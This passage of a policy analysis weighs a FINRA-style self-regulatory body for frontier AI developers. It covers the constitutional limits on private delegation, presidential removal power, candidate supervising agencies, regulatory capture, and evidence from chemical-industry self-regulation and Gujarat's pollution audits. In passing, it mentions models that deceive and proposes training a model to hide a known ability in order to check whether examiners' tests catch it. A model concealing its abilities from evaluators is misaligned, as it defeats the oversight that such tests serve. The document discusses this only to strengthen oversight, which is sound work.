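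Enforcement has proved harder to fix. The Authority can open investigations, fine people and sue them without the FTC's approval. Its penalties take effect at once unless an administrative judge or the FTC suspends them during an appeal.

The Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* upheld the law in December 2025 because the FTC has the final say. The FTC can review penalties, and it could also write rules that limit the Authority's investigations or require its permission for each one. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in June 2026. It considered review at the end of a case inadequate because the FTC could not overrule a decision to investigate or charge someone, and a company under investigation might settle before the FTC saw the case. An AI developer waiting to launch a model would feel strong pressure to settle.

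Texas, which joined the challenge, had argued that there was little supervision in practice. According to Texas's figures, which SCOTUSblog reported in 2024, there had been more than 2,000 rulings on racetrack safety and 375 doping actions since July 2022, but a judge had reviewed the penalty in only 13 cases, or about one in 180. Texas had an interest in making the supervision look weak, and many of the rulings may have been small fines that nobody disputed. An AI body with a dozen members would have far fewer cases, so its supervisor could plausibly review every serious one.

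The third dispute is *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, in which the appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC reviewed the decision. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025) reports that the panel split 2–1. The majority limited its ruling to expulsion, while Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole fast-track proceeding, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm. The majority also pointed out that FINRA was not enforcing federal law against Alpine in that proceeding, so a body enforcing duties that Congress wrote into an AI statute might get less leeway. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

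| Step | What the courts have held | Safest design for an AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Write a rule | An agency must approve it; the Fifth Circuit also wanted the agency to control its content | The supervisor approves every rule and can rewrite it |
| Investigate a developer | The Fifth Circuit wants an agency able to overrule the decision; the Sixth accepts later review | The supervisor can stop a case or take it over |
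| Impose a fine | The Sixth Circuit accepts later review; the Fifth does not | The fine waits until the supervisor has reviewed it |
| Expel a member | The SEC must probably review it first | The supervisor makes the final decision |

In early September, petitions from both horseracing cases were pending at the Supreme Court. The Trump administration wanted the Court to reverse the Fifth Circuit. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes the Authority as a private entity that proposes rules and helps the FTC enforce the law. Until the Court settles the disagreement, an opponent of an AI body could try to sue in a circuit more likely to rule in its favor. SpaceX, for example, has its headquarters in Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit.

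### The claim that FINRA is itself unconstitutional

The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, objects to the FINRA model on grounds that no amount of supervision would resolve. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that FINRA violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs how people who exercise significant federal power are appointed, normally by presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. FINRA's staff write rules, examine brokers and enforce securities law, but were not appointed that way. In Morgan's view, a similar regulator for AI would be unlawful for the same reason. The foundation made the same argument against FINRA in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

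FINRA argued in 2023 that delegation to private bodies was deeply rooted in American history and that Alpine's theory threatened dozens of other self-regulatory organizations, according to Bloomberg Law's *FINRA Defends Self-Regulatory Model as Dating to Founding of US* (2023). The possible disruption to those organizations is a good reason to expect judges to be cautious, but it doesn't show that Morgan has misread the clause. A racing company has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether Congress had to follow the clause when it gave the Horseracing Authority its powers. Supreme Court Report, a website that tracks the Court's docket, estimated in September that there was a 28% chance the justices would hear the case, compared with about 4% for a typical paid petition.

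The clause also complicates attempts to solve the delegation problem by giving the government more control. A body that is legally private can still count as part of the government under the Constitution. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was part of the government, partly because Congress had created it for public purposes and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. An AI body with a similar board might avoid the private-delegation problem, but its leaders would probably need appointments that satisfy the Constitution, and the president might be able to dismiss them.

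Thomas's board is somewhere in between, since the supervisor could veto new governors but not choose them. He suggests that the statute might name the first independent governors, which seems risky because Congress could not appoint them itself if a court decided they were federal officers.

### Frazier's argument against copying FINRA

Kevin Frazier, the Texas law professor, takes the case for delegation seriously but considers it incomplete. In the abstract of his paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, which Legal Theory Blog published in August, he argues that the science of testing AI needs more investment than government institutions are well suited to make, and that other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than one run by the U.S. government. He also argues that self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers that its advocates may not fully acknowledge.

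The main difficulty is that a private regulator with the power to block a model's release needs close government supervision to be lawful, but supervision brings the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid (Frazier 2026, *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Cato Institute). The securities industry's self-regulatory organizations gradually came under tighter SEC control for related reasons. Frazier expects the same to happen to an AI body that writes standards, investigates, judges and punishes.

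He would therefore divide the work between private bodies and federal agencies. A private body for cybersecurity could answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and another for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard for testing. Private bodies could test, audit and issue provisional certificates. A federal agency would make any decision that forces a company to disclose records, punishes it or keeps its model off the market, or would at least review the decision before it took effect.

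That division would be easier to defend in court, but it would work less well for verifying AI companies. If a developer tests a model for both biological and cyber risks before a release, the results may go into one launch memo, and the same managers may decide what to do about them. Two examiners would need many of the same logs, and each might miss a problem that was obvious from the whole file. There is also no existing agency that would obviously oversee the risk of losing control of an AI system. Frazier recognizes another danger, that developers would try to fall under whichever body was most lenient.

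### What supporters reply

Supporters accept most of the legal constraints and think a good statute could meet them. Thomas would let the supervisor rewrite the SRO's rules, but only on subjects listed in the statute. The supervisor would have to take public comments when it requested a rule, explain its actions and defend disputed changes in court.

Hoefer argues in the Washington Examiner that the hard constitutional question arises only if Congress makes membership compulsory. A voluntary body could learn how to test models in the meantime, and he wants any later federal review to be substantial rather than nominal. He is probably right about the law, but without compulsory membership, developers could more easily ignore a bad finding.

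Supervision also seems likely to cause less delay than Frazier suggests. Because the organization would have only a dozen members, its supervisor could approve a year's examinations in advance, so examiners wouldn't need permission for each visit. Congress could set a deadline for reviewing penalties and, as Frazier proposes, specify whether a model may stay available with temporary safeguards while its developer appeals. If a dangerous model needed to be taken down quickly, the supervisor could order that directly. The Commerce Department needed only three days to act against Anthropic in June, and because it is a government agency, nobody could have objected that a private body was exercising the power.

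Political independence is harder to preserve. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning implies that an agency should be able to stop a private body's investigation. If Congress granted that power, the agency could end an investigation into a company the president liked before the examiners had read the logs. Congress could partly remedy this by requiring the agency to publish its reasons whenever it stopped an investigation. The company might still escape punishment, but the public would know it had been investigated.

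### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 91 years, Congress could bar presidents from dismissing the leaders of some agencies without a specific reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended that protection for agencies that exercise executive power. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the Court ruled 6–3 on 29 June that President Trump had lawfully dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

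DLA Piper (2026) lists the federal energy and nuclear regulators among the agencies affected. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to treat the Federal Reserve as an exception because it thought the Reserve did not exercise executive power. Congress probably couldn't extend the exception to an AI supervisor, because the supervisor would approve binding rules and punish companies.

This is why Thomas relies on the SRO's private board for independence. A new president could replace the supervisor's leadership on his first day, but the SRO would still have the same governors.

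Others worry about what that president could do through the supervisor. *A President Unbound*, an essay in the California Law Review, cites Chief Justice William Rehnquist's 1988 opinion that a president's power to dismiss commissioners at will could have a "coercive influence" on a commission. A supervisor's chief who wanted to keep the job might leave a favoured company alone without an explicit order. Under Thomas's plan, the supervisor would approve the SRO's budget, review its penalties and be able to punish the SRO itself. The statutory minimum for the levy on computing power would limit how far the supervisor could cut the budget, but the supervisor could still refuse to uphold a fine.

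The private board's independence could also count against it in court. National HBPA, which represents horse owners and trainers, stresses in *HBPA Confident That 5th Circuit Will Rule HISA Unconstitutional a Third Time* that the FTC can't appoint or remove the Horseracing Authority's directors, whereas the FCC appoints the nonprofit's board in *Consumers' Research*. The Sixth Circuit still upheld the Authority, so an independent board isn't necessarily unconstitutional. But the more independent the board is from the president, the more control over rules and penalties Congress will probably have to give the supervisor, whose leaders the president can dismiss.

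A private board still seems worth having. A president would find it harder to invent a case against a company he disliked, because he would need cooperation from staff he didn't employ. But the board would do much less to make him act on a genuine case against a company he favoured.

### Which agency could supervise

Bessent's plan names the SEC, but the SEC would need new legislation because its authority over self-regulatory organizations (SROs) concerns securities. Congress has already written statutes under which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the electricity reliability body, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises the National Futures Association, and the FTC supervises the Horseracing Authority. Kahn was therefore wrong to report in July that only the SEC has a statute expressly letting it delegate powers to SROs and supervise them. Congress could write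 a similar law for almost any agency.

| Candidate | Technical skill | Security clearances | Experience with SROs | Exposure to politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Little experience with frontier models | No system for cleared work, according to Thomas | The most, including FINRA and the stock exchanges | The president can dismiss its commissioners |
| CAISI, now CAISSI | Already tests frontier models | Can work with security agencies that have cleared staff | None | High; part of a department, with staff reportedly answering informally to a White House office |
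| New agency | None until it hires | Would have to build a system | None | The president could dismiss its head; Congress might take years to create it |
| Energy Department and its regulatory commission | Strong scientists at the national laboratories | Strong, from nuclear weapons work | The commission supervises the electricity body | The president can dismiss the secretary and the commissioners |
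| FTC | Investigates technology companies but doesn't test frontier models | Little cleared work | Supervises the Horseracing Authority | The president can dismiss its commissioners, as *Slaughter* confirmed |

Thomas prefers to build the supervisor from CAISI. He would move CAISI's model testing and its coordination with other agencies out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which isn't a regulator, but keep them in the Commerce Department. CAISI's work on standards and foreign models would stay at the institute. He rejects the Treasury because it is distant from the technology, and committees of several agencies because they have proved cumbersome. He thinks the Energy Department lacks a regulatory culture and would treat every question as one about energy.

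Technical skill is probably the right place to start, because people who have supervised FINRA would be easier to hire than people who can test a frontier model. But CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Before the resignation in July, according to Kahn, the administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Many of the people best able to judge a developer's tests have worked for a developer, so a supervisor that excluded all of them would struggle to find qualified people.

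The Energy Department looks stronger than Thomas allows, at least as a partner. Its laboratories could test models for nuclear and some biological dangers without building a new system for classified work. They would be less help in determining whether a manager at Google had ignored a bad result. A supervisor based on CAISI could borrow the laboratories' scientists for those tests and hire former SEC examiners for the rest of the work.

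### Judging the examiners

Government supervision of the SRO could meet constitutional requirements even if the supervisor didn't know whether the SRO was effective. The Supreme Court accepted approval "regardless of how freely given," and an official can approve a test without understanding it.

A supervisor that can't test models could still catch some poor examinations. It could check whether the examiners chose their own questions, spoke to staff without a manager present and compared the tested model with the released one. It could also notice if they spent three weeks at one company and two days at another. The SEC already has people who know how to make these checks.

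The supervisor could also test the examiners by planting faults, much as American medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose contents the organizer already knows. It might give them a copy of a developer's records in which it had deleted a test run or swapped one version of a model for another. Suppose it planted 20 faults, one at a time, and required the examiners to find at least 16. Examiners who normally found 90% of such faults would pass about 96% of the time, while those who found half would pass less than 1% of the time. Examiners who found 70% would still pass almost a quarter of the time, so the supervisor would need to repeat the exercise to identify mediocre ones.

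This works best for records, where a supervisor with modest technical skill can create the faults. Checking whether an SRO's biology test reveals what a model can really do is much harder. Someone would have to train a model to hide a known ability, or give the same model to a better team and compare the results. A supervisor without such a team might be unable to tell whether a model passed every test because it was safe or because the tests were too easy.

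## Whether the firms examined would capture the body

A test may also be too easy because the companies taking it wanted an easy one. A regulator is captured when it serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. This can happen without bribery. An examiner may gradually adopt a developer's view of its own problems, or a board may put off fining a company that pays a third of the regulator's costs.

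FINRA's critics think something like capture has already happened there. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, considers its fines too low and thinks some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", but labelled none in the first year, when the consulting firm SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. That evidence is at most suggestive, because SLCG advises lawyers who sue brokers and a slow start can look much like capture from outside.

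### Money, seats, staff and access

Joseph Hoefer, who supports an AI body, concedes in the Washington Examiner that capture is an especially important question when there are only a handful of members. Suppose twelve members split the cost of an SRO's 120 examiners equally, so that each pays for ten. A voluntary SRO that lost a member would have to dismiss ten examiners or charge the other members more, so its managers would want to keep every member content. If fees rose with revenue, as many of FINRA's do, two or three developers might pay for most of the people inspecting them.

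Companies with board seats can protect themselves without blocking an investigation, by voting to cut the budget for a test their models would fail or to appoint a chief executive who prefers to settle cases. They may also vote together because some own shares in others, as Google and Amazon do in Anthropic. Thomas lists voting blocs based on cross-ownership among the dangers that independent governors should guard against.

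Staff can have conflicts of interest involving both future and past employers. An examiner who hopes to work at Google in two years has a reason not to upset it, and one who came from Anthropic may still own its shares. If she kept $5 million in shares and her report led to a suspension that cut their value by 4%, she would lose $200,000.

Developers also control much of what examiners need. Examiners can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, and long tests need computing power that a few of the same companies own. Some of the examiners' methods will also come from developers, who will know the methods' weak points. A developer could help examiners for years without asking for anything in return, but they would know what they could lose by offending it. Paying them from another source wouldn't remove this dependence, so they would need a legal right to the models and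 records.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the whole chemical industry suffered, and in 1989 the main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

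King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme made plants cleaner. Federal law requires manufacturers to report their toxic emissions, so they had figures for 3,606 chemical facilities, inside and outside the programme, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of the same size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than other companies.

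When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. That check relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' progress, but weak evidence that it slowed them down. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same years, so anyone looking only at the overall trend might have thought the programme was a success.

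King and Lenox suspected that membership partly served to hide bad companies by making them harder to tell apart from good ones. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory programme. That is worrying if people trusted a membership that meant little, but they may have had good reason to trust it.

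There is some evidence that membership reduced accidents, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar nonmembers, the estimate was only 0.66, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting point.

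One possible reason accidents fell but emissions didn't improve faster is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while toxic emissions mostly harm other people. If that's right, an AI body run by its members would do best on failures that also cost developers money, such as agents that damage customers' systems, and worse on testing whether models help people make biological weapons.

### What outside certification added

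The association overhauled the programme in 2002 and made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Independent auditors visited headquarters and plants to check whether a company had a proper management system. They did not check how much its plants emitted.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members of the programme with other chemical companies, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certification may have had effects too small for these studies to detect, but neither result suggests a large effect.

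These findings are directly relevant to the September accord and California's new laws, because both rely on audits of a company's controls. A developer could have excellent procedures for scheduling, recording and approving a biology test even if the test itself reveals almost nothing.

Still, AI auditors may have more to contribute than Responsible Care's did. The magazine Quality Digest reported that only 25% of Responsible Care went beyond what the law required by 2002, down from 87% in 1988. So when certification arrived, the government already regulated most of what the programme covered. AI developers have far fewer legal duties, so a competent audit could find more problems that nobody else is looking for. A dozen famous companies would also find it harder to use their membership to conceal poor compliance than the 160 members Responsible Care had by 1996.

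King and Lenox's study would be hard to repeat for AI, because no public database covers the safety tests of both members and nonmembers. A self-regulatory body's own statistics wouldn't be a substitute. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. Without figures for similar plants outside the programme, nobody can tell how much of that fall the programme caused. SAFA could publish similar figures on its members' test scores, but they would have the same limitation.

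### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years with the same factory and let the regulator bar auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably never took all the measurements.

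*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants and left the rest to hire auditors as before. At the chosen plants, they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

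Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%, according to Duflo and colleagues. Across all pollutants, 29% of audits falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

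The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 28%, with the dirtiest plants making the largest cuts. They had reason to worry about an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of almost 10% of plants in the year before the trial. Gujarat's government adopted the reforms in January 2015.

This is probably the best evidence on who should pay AI's examiners, because the trial assigned plants to the new system at random. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The common fund came from money raised for the study, so the trial doesn't show what happens when the examined companies finance the fund and help govern it. The regulator was also unusually committed. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator approved the changes and had people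 on the study team.

| In Gujarat | In a body for AI developers | What would be harder |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment among 18 audit firms in the first year | Random assignment of examiners to developers | Few people are qualified, and many have worked for a developer |
| Fixed pay from an outside fund | Salaries from the SRO | Members may fund the SRO and sit on its board |
| Independent repeats of 20% of readings, typically about ten days later | A second team reruns a fifth of the tests | Results depend on the tester's skill |
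| Extra pay for accuracy | Extra pay for matching the second team's results | Both teams might miss the same danger |
| A regulator that could close a plant | A supervisor that could suspend a model | No such supervisor exists yet |

AI would be easier to audit than factory emissions in one respect. Emissions change from day to day, but a saved copy of a model stays the same, so a second team can test exactly what the first one tested. If an examiner reported five results as better than they were, and each had a 20% chance of being retested, there would be a 67% chance that the second team retested at least one of them.

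Unlike the auditors under the September accord, an SRO's own examiners wouldn't need a developer to hire them again the next year. That would make them more independent, but less so if members could influence who examined them or how much the examiners were paid.

### What AI evaluators disclose about their ties

METR has probably gone furthest to avoid taking developers' money. It relies mainly on donations, takes no funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. But it accepts "significant free tokens", meaning companies let it use their models without paying.

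METR could probably manage without the $400,000 of free use it accepted from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. That was less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August it had raised in six months. Its dependence on the companies for access is more serious, because donations can't buy access to unreleased models. METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving it more editorial independence in early 2026 than in previous assessments. The change is welcome, but it means the companies were deciding how independent their evaluator could be. METR's dependence on them for access also influenced some of the wording of its Hugging Face report.

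According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and it takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

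Apollo's rules are sensible, and its published work on deception in OpenAI's models suggests that being paid hasn't stopped it from reporting problems. But an evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still want to be hired again. That was the problem in Gujarat, where a reputation for leniency helped auditors win business.

METR's refusal of company money and Apollo's rules about fees would not remove the influence of career prospects. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI, and people move easily between evaluators and developers. Apollo's published rules cover financial interests but set no waiting period for staff who leave to join a company they have evaluated. An SRO could at least publish where each examiner worked before and after, so outsiders could see whether lenient examiners tended to get good jobs.

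### Which safeguards look strong

Thomas would give independent governors a majority of board seats, as FINRA does. He counts 12 public governors on FINRA's board and 10 from the industry, which matches its by-laws only if FINRA's chief executive counts as public. The industry governors could win a vote if two public governors joined them, and tie it if one did. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn in their Council on Foreign Relations article about "composition drift", in which public governors acquire new conflicts of interest and the board's priorities change with them. For example, a professor with no ties to Google might join the board and accept a Google research grant a year later. An independent majority is worth having, but FINRA has one and still faces complaints of leniency.

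Thomas's rule that a majority of industry governors must approve each new independent governor could make capture easier. On a board with ten industry governors, five could block any candidate by withholding their votes, and the nominating committee would soon stop proposing blunt critics. The Gujarat trial suggests that giving companies that much say over who judges them is risky. Letting the industry strike one or two names from a list, as lawyers do with jurors, would be safer.

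Thomas's levy on computing power would protect the examiners' budget better than an annual negotiation over fees, but it wouldn't give them access to any logs. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would use industry money for shared testing equipment but not for standard-setting. That division makes sense because a company gains more from influencing what counts as a pass than from paying for the computers that run the test.

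Randomly assigning examiners is the best-supported option, although Gujarat tested it only in combination with other reforms. It would also cost an SRO very little. Examiners would need time to learn how a company works, so the SRO could draw names every two years instead of before every test. It could exclude anyone who owns shares in the company or recently worked there. Regular rotation alone seems much weaker, since Gujarat's auditors were filing false reports even though the state already limited them to three years with the same company.

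Publishing findings would help outsiders only if the findings were true. If Gujarat had published its old audit reports, it would have spread their false figures more widely. An SRO should therefore have a second team check a random sample of its findings, and publish the results for each developer, along with a list of any tests or records the developer refused to provide. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge it.

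Whistleblowers can reveal pressure that never appears in a report, as OpenAI's did after the Hugging Face attack. Thomas suggests that a developer's safety officers might need a licence from the SRO to approve certain tests. An officer could then tell an impatient manager that signing a false result might end her own career. Thomas doesn't propose protections for whistleblowers, which the SRO's own examiners would also need. California's law protects developers' employees, but it probably wouldn't cover an examiner who told the supervisor that her boss had softened a finding. The chemical and Gujarat studies didn't test such protections, so the evidence for them comes from individual scandals. Still, the protections would be inexpensive and hard for a company to get around.

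A supervisor able to punish the SRO is probably the most important safeguard. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close a plant, while Responsible Care had no such authority behind its codes. King and Lenox note that the nuclear operators' institute twice gave its own assessments of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered one shutdown. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, King writes that successful programmes rely on impartial checks and either pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation. These cases differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the supervisor's effect. A supervisor also needs its own evidence about the examiners, because a captured SRO would be unlikely to report itself.

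### Are public agencies any harder to capture?

Thomas replies that every regulatory system can be captured, and that the designers of an SRO can at least build in checks. He is right that public regulators can be captured too. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that a federal inspector of offshore oil platforms had inspected one company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it.

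Supporters can also argue that an SRO makes the industry's influence easier to see, because its members have named seats, recorded votes and published fees. The public learned of Mark Zuckerberg's private objections to an AI regulator, by contrast, only because someone told reporters. But the inspector general who exposed the oil inspector was a public official with a legal right to investigate, and a private body need not have such an official. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records, doesn't cover FINRA. An SRO would make influence visible only if its statute or charter required it to publish votes, conflicts of interest and the reasons for dropping a case.

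Random retests would show whether those rules were working. Suppose twelve developers each make four major releases a year, and a government team retests ten of the models that the SRO passed. If 29% of the passes were false, as in Gujarat under the old system, the team would have a 97% chance of finding at least one in the first year, provided its own tests were accurate. If only 6% were false, roughly the rate under the new system, the chance would be 46%. Retests would therefore expose large-scale leniency quickly but might take several years to reveal a milder bias.

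Supporters would be wrong about visibility if outsiders kept learning about pressure on examiners from leaked emails rather than from the SRO's own records. Their comparison with public agencies also needs testing. An outside team could use the same methods to retest a sample of models that government examiners had passed, and see whether false passes were rarer than at the SRO.
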